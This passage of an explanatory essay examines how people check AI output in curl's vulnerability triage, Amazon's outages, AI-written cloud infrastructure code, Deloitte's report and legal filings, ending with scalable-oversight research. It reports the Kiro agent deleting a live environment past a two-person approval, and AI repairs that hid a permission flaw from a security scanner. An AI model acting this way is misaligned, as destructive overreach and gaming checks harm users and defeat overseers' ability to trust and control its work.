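The AI tools are still useful for finding faults. Before the Mythos scan, other AI tools had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl in less than a year. In *A human in control*, a 2026 post, Stenberg says that human reviewers are much better than AI reviewers overall, but that AI reviewers often find a problem or two in a complicated change after the humans have run out of objections. The maintainers use both, and people decide which changes go into curl.

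### Why better reports take longer

The worst reports used to take only a few minutes to review. A reviewer who finds one impossible statement can often stop reading, but accepting a report means checking everything that matters in it. Reports that looked good but were wrong, like the one about HTTP/3, took the longest to dismiss. An accurate report may take longer still, because the team then has to rate the severity, check or write a fix, find out which versions contain the fault and, if it is a vulnerability, write the public warning.

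In slides from October 2026, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg wrote that each issue takes hours to days, and that the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed the problem. AI also makes the reports longer. They now run to hundreds of lines and often explain the same thing several times. The team also receives duplicates because different people run similar tools on the same code.

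In July 2025 Stenberg estimated that each report occupied three or four people for half an hour each, and sometimes up to three hours. Some of these people had only about three hours a week for curl. During one stretch of October 2026, about ten reports arrived per day, which would have meant 15 hours of work a day even if each had needed only three people for half an hour. When Stenberg wrote *The pressure* (2026), reports were arriving at just over one a day, and he was already spending nearly all his time on them. His wife had told him she was worried about his hours.

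Finding flaws has become much cheaper than judging them. Stenberg's slides include an example from the company Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would cost about $128,000, roughly 400 times as much as the scan.

Other projects have a backlog too. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 open-source projects and knew that 629 of the vulnerabilities, or about 12%, had been fixed. Some projects may have fixed vulnerabilities without telling Anthropic, and others may have had little time to respond. But outside security firms help check the findings before Anthropic sends them, and the reports evidently still have to wait for maintainers to review them.

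### Forms, bans and rewards

Stenberg first tried to identify AI reports by adding a question to the submission form that asked reporters whether they had used AI. This worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting it. He also banned people who sent slop, but they could open a new account the next day. Mocking them in public helped a little.

curl ended the rewards to remove the motive for sending slop. The number of reports fell afterwards, but it is hard to say how much of the fall was due to the money, because curl moved reporting from HackerOne to GitHub on the day the rewards ended, and some reporters may not have followed. Slop was already turning up in the new inbox by 12 February 2026, according to Stenberg's weekly email of that date. *curl security moves again* (2026) explains that the team went back to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards, because GitHub's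 system lacked features it needed. Reports soon arrived faster than ever.

The reward money was probably not the only cause of the slop either. HackerOne compared curl with other open-source projects that paid rewards, including Ruby and Node, and found that their numbers had stayed mostly flat while curl's had risen sharply. An audience member at Stenberg's FOSDEM talk said their project had never paid rewards, yet its reports had increased by 600%. Better AI tools seem a more likely explanation for the rise in quality from March, since maintainers of many other projects told Stenberg they were seeing the same trend.

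In July 2026 the team stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month, except from customers with paid support contracts. The maintainers rested, reviewed new features and worked on code they had neglected. Stenberg called the break possibly the project's best decision in a long while, though he doesn't know whether attackers took advantage of it. By October the team was overwhelmed again.

### Public reports and a limit of two

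In its next change, on 26 October, curl began asking people to post suspected vulnerabilities of low or medium severity publicly on GitHub, where anyone can help assess and fix them. Only high and critical ones stay private. Stenberg acknowledges that this doesn't reduce the work per report and gives attackers a little more time to exploit a flaw before users receive the fix, but he hopes more people will share the work.

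The 45 findings from Anthropic were an early test. Stenberg posted them one by one over several days to soften the impact on the team. By 18 November, the maintainers had reached an initial verdict on all of them, but 11 of the bugs were still unfixed. It is too early to tell how much outsiders will contribute. A useful opinion about a report's severity requires much of the maintainers' knowledge, and an outsider who lacks it may only add another comment for them to read.

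The project has also had to limit proposed changes to its code. In January Stenberg expected these to be easy to manage, because about 200 automatic checks run on each one before a person needs to look at it. By October, contributions made with AI had increased steeply, and some were poor. Many people pasted long AI-written explanations instead of answering in their own words. In his weekly email of 24 October 2026, Stenberg suspected that some did this because they "simply don't understand the change" their AI agent had made.

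He only suspects this, because he can't see how the contributors work. Some of them may understand the code well but dislike writing, or write poor English. But if he is right, a contributor whose code passes the automatic checks learns that it works in the cases somebody thought to test, and learns little about whether it belongs in curl. If a maintainer asked why the code does something, the contributor would just pass the question to the agent and send back its answer.

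The project responded by allowing each contributor only two open proposals at a time. In October the rule was still too new for clear results. One advantage over the declaration form is that it applies to everyone, so it doesn't rely on contributors being honest about whether they use AI. A contributor could get round it with a second account, as banned reporters did. The rule also limits how much unfinished work one person can leave for the maintainers, but it doesn't test whether that person understands the work.

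Stenberg has suggested a simple way for people who report vulnerabilities to test whether they understand the problem. They should begin with a short paragraph, written by themselves, about what the problem is and what harm it could do. Anyone who can't write it needs to study the problem more before sending the report. A chatbot could also write the paragraph, so the test works only for people who want to know whether they understand.

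## Amazon: AI advice, outages and the dispute over senior sign-off

The curl maintainers judge code they know well, but engineers at a company as large as Amazon often depend on systems that other teams built and still run. Even a very good engineer can therefore be a non-expert on the system they are about to change. Two incidents at Amazon are easy to confuse because the Financial Times broke both stories and Amazon disputed both, but they involved different parts of the company and different mistakes.

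| | December 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What failed | Cost Explorer, a tool that customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud business, use to track their spending | Amazon's shopping site and app |
| Effect | A 13-hour interruption in one region, in mainland China | Four severe incidents in a week, one lasting six hours |
| What the AI did | An agent changed a live system | A tool gave an engineer wrong advice, in one of the incidents |
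| Amazon's explanation | Someone had set up access permissions wrongly | The advice came from an outdated internal wiki |

### The agent that deleted an environment

In mid-December 2025, AWS engineers let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes to a live system. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", according to four people cited in a Financial Times report that GeekWire summarises. An environment is the servers and settings that a program runs on. Deleting and recreating one is often a good way to repair a test system, which no customer is using.

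In its public reply, Amazon called the interruption "extremely limited" and said no customers had contacted it about it. It blamed a misconfigured role (the set of permissions a person or program has) and said the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* quotes the company calling AI's involvement a "coincidence".

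Both accounts could be true. An engineer with the same permissions could have deleted the environment, but most engineers would probably have hesitated first. According to The Decoder, a senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent work "without intervention" and that the results were "small but entirely foreseeable". Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*, a digest of news coverage, adds that Kiro normally needs two people's approval to make changes but had its operator's permissions, which were wider than expected. If that is right, Amazon already had a review requirement, and the permissions let the agent bypass it.

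The newspaper also reported a second outage involving an AI tool. Amazon called the claim that the outage had affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson then told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in the company.

### Two accounts of March

On Thursday 5 March 2026, Amazon shoppers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts for about six hours. The outage was one of four high-severity incidents that week, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). The following Tuesday, the company's retail engineers discussed the outages at their weekly operations meeting.

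*‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes what the Financial Times found in internal Amazon emails and briefings. One briefing mentioned a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning widespread damage, and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, reportedly wrote that a meeting would introduce new safeguards, including a requirement that senior engineers approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* presented this rule as already in force. Roytburg reports that the Financial Times had also seen two versions of a document for the meeting. The first traced AI-assisted incidents back to the third quarter of 2025, and the second no longer mentioned AI.

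Amazon replied that the week's outages were unrelated to each other and that only one involved AI tools. In that case an engineer had followed inaccurate advice, which an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and that it had not introduced new approval requirements for engineers using AI. Yet in the same statement it called the cause of the incident involving the AI tool "unrelated to AI", apparently meaning that its systems should have stopped one engineer's mistake from spreading so far.

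Some of the disagreement is about wording. If an engineer changes a setting by hand because a chatbot suggested it, the change is AI-assisted but contains no AI-written code, so Amazon's denial doesn't contradict the briefing on that point. Amazon's "only one" also refers to a single week, while the briefing described a trend over several months. Whether AI contributed to a longer series of outages remains disputed.

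Treadwell may have proposed the approval rule without Amazon ever adopting it, which would fit both the email and the denial, but Amazon hasn't said so. Amazon did tighten its reviews in another way. NDTV, citing Business Insider, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 important retail systems, during which engineers had to document each change and get two reviews before releasing it. Whether a change needed this extra review depended on the system it affected, whereas under the disputed rule it would have depended on the engineer's rank and use of AI.

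Both accounts have weaknesses. The Financial Times relied on leaked documents and unnamed employees, and Amazon says the newspaper corrected some of its first claims. Amazon sells AI coding tools to its cloud customers, so it has a reason to play down the tools' part in its own outages.

### Why a good engineer might believe the wiki

Amazon hasn't published the advice, but an invented example shows how such a mistake could happen. According to a shop's wiki page, the second of its two groups of payment servers is a spare that anyone may restart. This was true until another team began sending a third of all payments through the second group and forgot to update the page. An engineer asks an AI tool how to clear a stuck process. The tool finds the page and recommends restarting the second group.

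Restarting a spare server is a cautious step, so the advice wouldn't worry a competent engineer. It is wrong only because of which servers are handling payments today, and general engineering skill doesn't reveal that. A senior engineer from another team might well approve the restart, while a junior engineer who looks after those servers would object. The reported sign-off rule chose reviewers by seniority, which helps catch poor engineering but doesn't guarantee that the reviewer knows the system. A second reviewer adds little if both reviewers rely on the same wiki page, just as a guru's followers add little to the guru's opinion in Goldman's example.

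The system's owner is therefore the best person to ask, though the system may no longer have one. Roytburg notes that Amazon laid off about 14,000 corporate workers in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January. Nobody has connected these layoffs with the outdated wiki, but when people leave, some of their pages are left with no one to correct them.

The date of the last edit, which a wiki page usually shows, can help too. An engineer who sees that a page was last edited three years ago may wonder what has changed, but won't see the date if the AI tool gives only its conclusion. The date is a weak clue, though, because an old page can still be right and a recent edit may only have corrected a spelling mistake. It would be safer to check how many payments the second group is handling before restarting it, but the engineer has to realise that the advice depends on this. Asking the tool which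 facts about the system it has assumed, and where it found each one, would be a good start.

In October 2026 Amazon revised its guidelines for software engineers. Engineers should embrace AI but recognise when it doesn't help, according to *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026). That is reasonable, but an engineer can't tell from plausible advice alone that it is based on an old page.

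### What a correct cloud design has to do

Companies often describe their cloud systems in files, a practice known as infrastructure as code. A tool such as Terraform or AWS's CloudFormation then creates the servers, databases, networks and permissions listed in the files. A design can succeed at one of the levels below and fail at the next.

| Level | What it means | What a non-expert can observe |
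|---|---|---|
| Valid | The file follows the tool's rules | Everything, because a command lists the errors |
| Deploys | The cloud provider accepts the file and creates what it describes | Success or failure, though trying it can cost money or change a live system |
| Does what was intended | The system behaves as its users need | Everyday behaviour, but seldom what happens under heavy traffic or after a fault |
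| Secure | People can reach only what they should | Very little without a scan or a test attack |
| Affordable | Running it costs what the company expected | The bill, once it arrives |
| Recoverable | The company can restore the service and its data after a failure | Nothing, until a failure or a practice recovery |

Security is hard to observe for the same reason as at Moltbook, where the missing access rules caused no visible fault.

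Cost looks like the easiest level to check because anyone can compare a bill with a budget, but someone has to do it in time. Udinmwen (2026), in *Amazon's AI agents racked up huge bills while executives try to explain*, reports that Amazon accidentally spent $1.8 million on Claude for coding tasks, and that the overspending went unnoticed for nearly five months. An automatic alert at a spending limit would help with AI bills as well as server bills, and setting one takes no engineering knowledge.

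A manager who can't read a configuration file can also test recovery by asking the engineers to restore yesterday's customer records to a separate system, then checking for a few familiar orders. *Combining Serverless and High-Performance Computing Paradigms to support ML Data-Intensive Applications* (2025) notes that AWS's design principles include practising recovery.

### How often models reach each level

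*Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports the most complete test, because the researchers deployed what the models wrote. Six models wrote a CloudFormation file for each of 153 descriptions of AWS systems. When a file failed, the model received feedback and tried again, and if it kept failing, a cloud engineer told it what to change. A model could make up to 25 attempts in total.

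| Level | Result across the six models |
|---|---|
| Deploys on the first attempt | 24.6% on average, from 20.8% to 30.2% |
| Deploys within 25 attempts, with an engineer's help | Over 90% for every model |
| Final file has all the required components and settings | 25.2% on average, in a sample of 51 tasks |
| Final file passes every relevant security check | 8.4% on average, among files that deployed |

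Of the files with correct syntax, 42.7% failed when the researchers deployed them. Feedback then fixed most of the failures that produced an error message. No error message appears when a working system lacks a setting its user wanted, and far fewer files had all the settings the user wanted. Some of the requests were probably too vague to show what the user wanted, but a non-expert's request might be even vaguer.

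The security figure sounds worse than it is because a file failed if it missed even one check, and on average the files passed about three quarters of them. The scanner, Checkov, is also strict. In a later study, *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz, 2026), one of the most common failures it reported was that stored files had no copy in another region, a safeguard many small companies don't need.

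The models in Zhang and colleagues' test date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones do better on the early levels. In *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, Jouini (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 186 requests for Terraform files. On the first attempt, 158 files (84.9%) were valid. Of these, 144 (77.4% of the total) also produced a plan, which is Terraform's preview of what it would create, and 116 (62.4%) also met the rules expressing what the user wanted. Jouini didn't deploy anything or test security.

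His study also contains a small parallel to the wiki incident. After an older model, GPT-4o, had several chances to correct its files, 14 files still failed only because they broke a rule. When the model could read the rules, 11 of the 14 failures disappeared. Most of these rules required specific names that the request hadn't mentioned. Real companies have many similar conventions, which a model can't follow unless someone tells it about them.

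Vargas and colleagues tested security with two scanners, Checkov and the more lenient Trivy. When the request didn't mention security, none of the files from three commercial models passed Checkov and only 11 passed Trivy. A general request for encryption, secure connections and no public access raised a Claude Opus model's Trivy passes from 4 to 105. A non-expert could write that request. A detailed list of the exact checks raised the Claude model's total to 124, or 92.5% of its valid files, although only 23.1% passed Checkov. The same list reduced GPT-5.4's passes from 51 to 24, partly because the model attempted more complicated designs.

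A non-expert who runs a scanner and asks an AI to fix every warning may be left with flaws that the scanner no longer detects. *TerraProbe* (Alsaid, Nebolisa and Abbas, 2026) tested such repairs with older models. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model, removed the targeted warning in 83.3% of 96 cases. But of the 14 repairs to real projects that the researchers could examine closely, 10 removed the warning and left the flaw in place. In some, the model rearranged an overly broad permission so that the scanner no longer detected it. The exact share is uncertain with so few cases, but a clean scan after an AI repair is clearly weaker evidence of safety than a clean scan of a file that nobody has adjusted to satisfy the scanner.

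### Controls for errors that nobody notices

Approval by a senior engineer works only if that engineer sees the mistake. Other controls reduce the damage from mistakes that everyone has missed.

| Control | Does a reviewer have to notice the error? | What happens if nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| Senior approval | Yes | The change goes ahead |
| Peer review for production access | Yes, an error in who or what gets access | The person or agent gets the access |
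| Narrower permissions | No | The system still refuses any action outside the permissions |
| Staged release | No, but a person or an alarm must notice the effects | The change reaches a few users first |
| Automatic rollback | No, but an alarm must detect the effects | The system returns to its previous version |

Narrower permissions would have prevented the December deletion, whatever Kiro tried to do. But permissions only work if they are set correctly, and Amazon says these were not. It responded by requiring peer review for production access, which presumably means that a colleague must agree before an engineer or agent can change a live system. The reviewer's question is fairly easy, because most people can say whether an agent should be able to delete a system that customers are using, even though nobody can predict every change it might make.

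Narrower permissions might not have helped in March, because the engineer who followed the wiki's advice may have needed the access to do their job, but a staged release might have. In another invented case, a faulty change would break a shopping site for every customer for six hours. A reviewer who catches 90% of such changes cuts the average damage to a tenth. Without a reviewer, the company could release each change to 1% of customers first and have an alarm trigger a rollback after ten minutes. A faulty change would then affect a hundredth of the customers for a thirty-sixth of the time, cutting the damage to 1/3,600.

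This assumes that the alarm always works. If it misses one fault in 20, and those faults affect everyone for six hours, the average damage falls only about twentyfold. That is still better than the reviewer in this example, and it doesn't take up a senior engineer's time on every change.

Rollback can restore an old setting, but it can't recover deleted data without a backup. Zhang and colleagues point out that Terraform has no built-in rollback, so a failed deployment can leave half-finished resources that someone has to clear up by hand.

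Staged release and rollback also do little about faults that cause no visible trouble. If a change opens a customer database to strangers, the first 1% of customers can shop as usual, no alarm sounds and the release continues to the other 99%. If senior engineers can't review every change, a company should therefore have them review changes to access rules and backups before changes where a fault would stop the checkout page within minutes.

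## Regulation and law: the Deloitte report and false citations in court

When a report cites a book that doesn't exist, no system fails and no alarm goes off, as one might after a faulty change to a shopping site. In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, an IT system that automates penalties for welfare recipients who don't meet their obligations. Part of the job was to compare the system's code with the law and the department's policy. The contract was worth A$440,000, and Deloitte's final report is dated 4 July 2025.

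On 22 August a journalist sent the department a list of suspicious references. The department later released the email.

| Reference in the report | What was wrong |
|---|---|
| Two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford | Neither exists, though she has written blog posts with similar titles |
| A 2012 article by Carolyn Adams | It doesn't appear to exist |
| A 2024 article by Terry Carney | It exists under another title. Deloitte cited it in support of a modular system design, but according to the journalist it argues against excessive conditions on welfare |

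The report also misquoted a Federal Court judgment, according to SightsIn Plus, a business news site. Chris Rudge, who researches welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed the problem. He found more than a dozen fabricated points attributed to his colleagues, Accounting Times reported. Someone who knows his colleagues' work will question a title he has never heard of, but to most other readers, a footnote with a real scholar's name, a plausible title and a real publisher looks like any other.

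### Errors from a formatting job

Deloitte explained what had happened in a letter to the Department of Finance. DEWR had agreed to let Deloitte use AI to analyse the system's code, after Deloitte described the risks and precautions. At the end of the project, Deloitte's team also used AI for two small publishing jobs. They gave it their list of sources and draft citations and asked it to complete the citations in the right style. They also had it shorten a summary of a court case that Deanna Amato had brought against the government. Deloitte's staff reviewed the results and corrected some errors but missed others.

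A model used to format references may invent details to complete a citation, and anyone who checked the sources before this step would miss them. References therefore need a check after the last tool has processed them, even though formatting sounds too minor to need an expert.

DEWR had assessed the AI use it knew about, the code analysis. It then accepted the report and paid the final instalment without noticing the false references. Checking the two books in a library catalogue would have taken a few minutes and no legal training. The Carney article would have been harder to check because the journal, volume and year were right. Someone who found it might have corrected the title and moved on without reading the article. Only a person who knew the Amato case, or went back to the court's documents, could have noticed that the report summarised the case wrongly. A welfare department presumably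 employs such people, but they would have had to read that page with the case in mind.

Deloitte sent a corrected version on 26 September. Region, a Canberra news site, reported that it had more than a dozen fewer errors. DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review Final Report* (2025) describes the changes as a small number of corrections to references and footnotes, but Deloitte had also rewritten the Amato summary in the main text. The firm repaid A$97,587, about 22% of the contract. Deloitte wrote that it had told DEWR the cause of the errors, but DEWR replied that nobody had told it AI was the cause.

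In its revised *Statement of Assurance* (2025), Deloitte maintained that the corrections didn't affect its findings or recommendations. This could well be true of findings that came from the code, but the Carney article was cited to support a recommendation. If the recommendation is just as sound without the article, the footnote made its support look stronger than it was.

### 2,334 cases and no error rate

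False references are much better documented in court filings. In *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for citing decisions that ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a French legal researcher, has since collected such cases from around the world. He had found 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

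*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that most of the cases involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve lawyers. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 American entries in October, of which 885 (59%) involved people without a lawyer and 587 (39%) involved lawyers. The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate British list, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), in which 64% of the entries concern people representing themselves, 18% concern lawyers, and the rest are mixed or unclear.

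The counts can't show whether lawyers are more careful than people without lawyers, because nobody knows how many filings each group wrote with AI. If Americans without lawyers had made 100,000 such filings and lawyers 20,000, the recorded cases would amount to 0.9% of the first group's filings and 2.9% of the lawyers'. If the two totals were swapped, the figures would be 4.4% and 0.6%.

*AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, by the legal software company Clio, compares an earlier count of recorded hallucinations with 40 million American court cases and gets about one per 41,000 cases. Many of those cases probably involved no AI, so the figure doesn't measure how often AI use leads to hallucinations. AI use may now be common, though. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports that Stanford researchers found signs of AI in more than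 a third of this year's civil lawsuits, excluding debt collection, in two Californian counties.

The number of false citations is uncertain too. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, plus some where AI use was alleged but not confirmed. It doesn't cover false citations that no court discussed. False citations are also unusually likely to be caught in court, because the other side has a reason to look for them. Nobody has a similar reason to scrutinise a company's internal memo or every footnote in a consultant's report.

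The count in Charlotin's database fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better AI tools, and he doesn't think there are many cases, all things considered. He may be right, but some recent decisions may not have reached the database yet, and the remaining errors may be harder to spot. In February the Fifth Circuit, an American appeals court, observed that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or misstated law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*).

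To measure an error rate, researchers have to put a known set of questions to a tool and check all the answers. Varun Magesh and colleagues tested leading legal research tools this way in 2024. The tools look up real documents before they answer, but the study, published in 2025, found hallucination rates of 17% to 33%, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or if its source didn't support it, so the rates cover much more than invented cases. Current tools probably do better, but errors still occur. In April 2026 another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, dealt with a lawyer who had used a tool from the legal publisher Westlaw, and warned that products from trusted companies carry the risk too.

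### The duty to check after *Ayinde*

The leading English ruling is the High Court's *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), which covers two cases. In one, a junior barrister challenged Haringey council's failure to house a man while it reviewed a decision about his homelessness. Her written case cited five court decisions that didn't exist. She denied using AI to research or write it, and the court never established where the citations came from.

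The council's solicitor couldn't find the five decisions and wrote to the law centre that had hired the barrister. The barrister drafted a reply that referred to "cosmetic errors" and asked someone at the centre to look it over. The solicitor in charge told a colleague to send it after changing "I" and "me" to "we". The centre relied on barristers as specialists, so it did not normally check their citations. A judge ordered the barrister and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each.

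In the other case, a man claiming £89.4 million from a Qatari bank did his own legal research, partly with AI. His solicitor used the research in a witness statement without checking it. The documents before the court contained 45 citations, 18 of them to decisions that didn't exist. One of the invented decisions was attributed to Mrs Justice Dias, the judge dealing with the application. Many of the other decisions didn't support the point they were cited for or didn't contain the words quoted from them. A barrister had seen the papers and advised against the application, but according to the solicitor's side he hadn't mentioned the false citations.

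The High Court ruled that lawyers who use AI for legal research, or rely on research that someone else did with AI, must check the results against authoritative sources before using them in their work. Suitable sources include the government's database of legislation and the National Archives' collection of judgments, which anyone can search. The court disagreed with a tribunal's suggestion that users could also reduce the risk of false answers by telling the tool not to answer if it wasn't sure, saying this would make no material difference.

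The duty applies to lawyers, not to a manager who asks a chatbot about employment law. She can use the same databases, but how much they help depends on which part of the answer she is checking.

### Four checks on one housing question

A legal or regulatory answer is sound only if its source exists, supports the answer, is still in force and applies to the facts. For example, a food bank volunteer might be helping a man with the same problem as Mr Ayinde. The council has decided that he isn't a priority for housing, and he has asked it to review the decision. The volunteer asks a chatbot whether the council must house him during the review.

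In this invented conversation, the chatbot's answer is yes. It cites section 188(3) of the Housing Act 1996 as requiring this, and *El Gendi v Camden* [2020] EWHC 2435 (Admin) as the High Court decision confirming it. Both mistakes in the answer come from the barrister's document.

| Check | What the volunteer can do | Where she may need a lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| The source exists | Look up the Act and the case in official databases | Rarely |
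| It says what the answer claims | Read the subsection and the relevant part of the judgment | To tell a court's ruling from an argument it merely describes |
| It is still in force | See whether Parliament has changed the Act | To find out whether later courts have overturned a decision |
| It applies to these facts | Collect the letters, dates and medical evidence | To decide what the law means for this man |

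The Act and the reference number both exist, but the number belongs to a case about a charity's business rates. If the volunteer searches only for the number and sees a result, she may think she has confirmed the case, much as a web search seemed to confirm the 72-hour deadline. She also has to compare the names and get the judgment from somewhere other than the chatbot. When the court in *Mata* asked for the missing decisions, the lawyers supplied what looked like excerpts, which ChatGPT had also written.

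Reading section 188(3) takes her a minute. It says that the council "may secure" accommodation during a review, so the chatbot was wrong to say that it must. A reader needs no legal training to see the difference.

Other misstatements take longer to find. In a Delaware dispute, a lawyer used AI to revise a brief without checking the citations, and the other side complained of false quotations. According to Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (2026), the lawyer's correction removed the quotation marks but left the false descriptions of the cases. Checking only the quotations against the judgments would have revealed nothing wrong with the new version. A reader would have had to read each judgment and decide whether the brief described it fairly.

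The government's legislation website can show the volunteer whether section 188 has changed. For court decisions, lawyers use a citator, a database that records how later courts have treated a case. Good ones usually require a paid subscription. Hicks, whose non-profit organisation is building a free one, cites tests by the legal AI company Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside. Such decisions are real and may say exactly what the model claims, so even a careful reading doesn't reveal that they were set aside.

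The volunteer is most likely to go wrong when she applies the law to the man's situation. She could reasonably read the word "may" and tell him that the council doesn't have to do anything. But a council's discretion has limits, and a housing lawyer would know what the council has to consider and whether the man could challenge this refusal. His health might matter a great deal. If he had applied in Wales, a different Act would govern his case. The chatbot's "yes" is wrong, but telling him only "no" could leave him without a place to stay.

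A company's compliance officer often does this part, because it depends on facts about the company, such as which licences it holds, which products it sells and what it has promised the regulator.

All four checks start from what the answer contains, so they can miss what it leaves out. In Harvey's tests, some models also dropped strong arguments from earlier filings or gave up points their client could have kept. Hicks thinks catching these errors requires a lawyer who knows the client and the case.

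### Would you act on this advice?

People might skip these checks if the answer already seems good enough to act on. Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024), in *Objection Overruled!*, tested this with 288 people in the UK. They wrote 18 questions about traffic, planning and property law, based on real ones from Reddit. ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, and a lawyer who specialised in the area both answered each question.

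In the first experiment, 100 participants each read nine answers by ChatGPT and nine by lawyers. They rated from 1 to 9 how far they agreed that they would feel confident acting on the advice. Half of them knew who had written each answer. A second experiment repeated the test with 78 new people, none of whom knew who had written the answers.

| Average confidence in acting on the advice | ChatGPT | Lawyers |
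|---|---|---|
| Author hidden, first experiment | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| Author hidden, second experiment | 7.08 | 6.82 |
| Author shown | 7.42 | 7.30 |

When participants didn't know the author, they felt more confident acting on ChatGPT's advice. The difference was only a quarter to half a point, but it appeared in both experiments. When they knew the author, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The evidence that knowing the author changed people's preferences (p = 0.04) is weaker than the evidence for the preference itself.

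The version with names is closer to asking a chatbot a question, because the person asking knows where the answer came from. In that version, participants trusted ChatGPT about as much as they trusted a specialist lawyer. The version without names is more like receiving a memo from a colleague who doesn't mention that a chatbot wrote it.

In a third experiment, 110 people tried to tell lawyers' answers from ChatGPT's. Participants had a 59% chance of rating a lawyer's answer as more likely to be a lawyer's than a ChatGPT answer, compared with 50% for guessing. ChatGPT's answers were shorter, averaging 124 words to the lawyers' 170, and scored as harder to read. The researchers suggest that people may have mistaken complicated language for quality. Lawyers also tend to hedge, which may make their advice less comfortable to act on.

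The researchers didn't assess whether the advice was correct, so the participants may sometimes have preferred the better answer, but one published example suggests otherwise. A man's father had received a ticket under what he called "Section 5(1)(a) of the Road Traffic Offenses law". ChatGPT repeated this name and said the section was about obstructing the road. The lawyer worked out that the ticket probably referred to the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, under which the offence is to break a traffic order for a particular road. A reader who tried to look up the law ChatGPT named would have discovered the problem, but the participants only had to rate the answers.

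### Ten scientists and their own papers

Experts can skip the references too. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026), ten scientists and engineers with 10 to 45 years of research experience judged an AI system's answers about papers they had written. Each chose three papers and wrote 12 questions about them. They first commented freely on the answers, then reviewed them again using a list of questions about possible errors.

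Without prompting, all ten scientists found misinterpretations of their work. Only one noticed false citation details, such as a wrong author, journal or page number, and only by chance, because the system had got that scientist's own name wrong. When shown the list, eight scientists identified such errors according to the paper's table, but the text mentions only five.

The system ran on Mixtral 8x7B, a small and fairly old model. A current one would probably make fewer mistakes of this kind, but that doesn't change what the scientists overlooked. They had less reason than most readers to look at the citations, since they already knew the papers and could judge the content from memory. A lawyer reading about a familiar area of law may likewise see no need to open a cited case if the legal principle sounds right. The barrister in *Ayinde* later argued that her underlying principles were sound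 and that other cases supported them, but the court said this entirely missed the point.

The scientist noticed a wrong name because it was their own, and Rudge noticed citations to books that his colleagues had never written. Neither was routinely checking every reference, so a false citation to a stranger's work could easily have gone unnoticed. The scientists' list included checking the citations whether or not anything seemed wrong. Much of that work doesn't require a scientist, such as spotting a citation to page 13 of a ten-page article. An assistant could check every reference this way, while the scientist decides whether the answer describes the experiment correctly.

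## Can AI help a non-expert judge, or replace the expert?

Checking that every cited article exists doesn't take a scientist, and a program could do much of that work. AI might take over more of the expert's job by helping non-experts tell right answers from wrong ones, or by judging the answers itself. AI developers have their own reason to study this, because they train models partly on people's ratings of answers, and fewer people can give reliable ratings as the answers get more specialised. Researchers call this problem scalable oversight.

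In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed an experimental design called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task where a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. Non-experts then try to get reliable answers from the model by any method except consulting experts or their writings. Experts grade the results only at the end. For example, people with no medical training might try to make a chatbot give only sound medical advice, which doctors would then grade. If a method keeps working on tasks that experts can check, that is some reason to trust it on tasks that nobody can check.

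Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran the first test in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. They simplified the design by using multiple-choice questions with known answers, so they didn't need experts to mark the answers. One set of questions came from school, university and professional exams. The other was about stories of around 5,000 words, which participants couldn't read in the five minutes they had per question. Participants could chat with an early Anthropic model as much as they liked.

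| Correct answers | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, at its best | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts, or readers with no time limit | 90% | 94% |

People using the model did better than either the model alone or people alone, but they were still well behind the experts. The results for people come from only four participants per task. The researchers excluded a fifth participant from each group who did so well alone (84% and 89%) that they hardly counted as a non-expert.

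But the participants may not have been judging the model's answers. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found that people were less likely to answer the exam questions correctly if they had exchanged more than one message with the model. They suggest that people did well by giving their own answer when they knew it and accepting the model's when they didn't.

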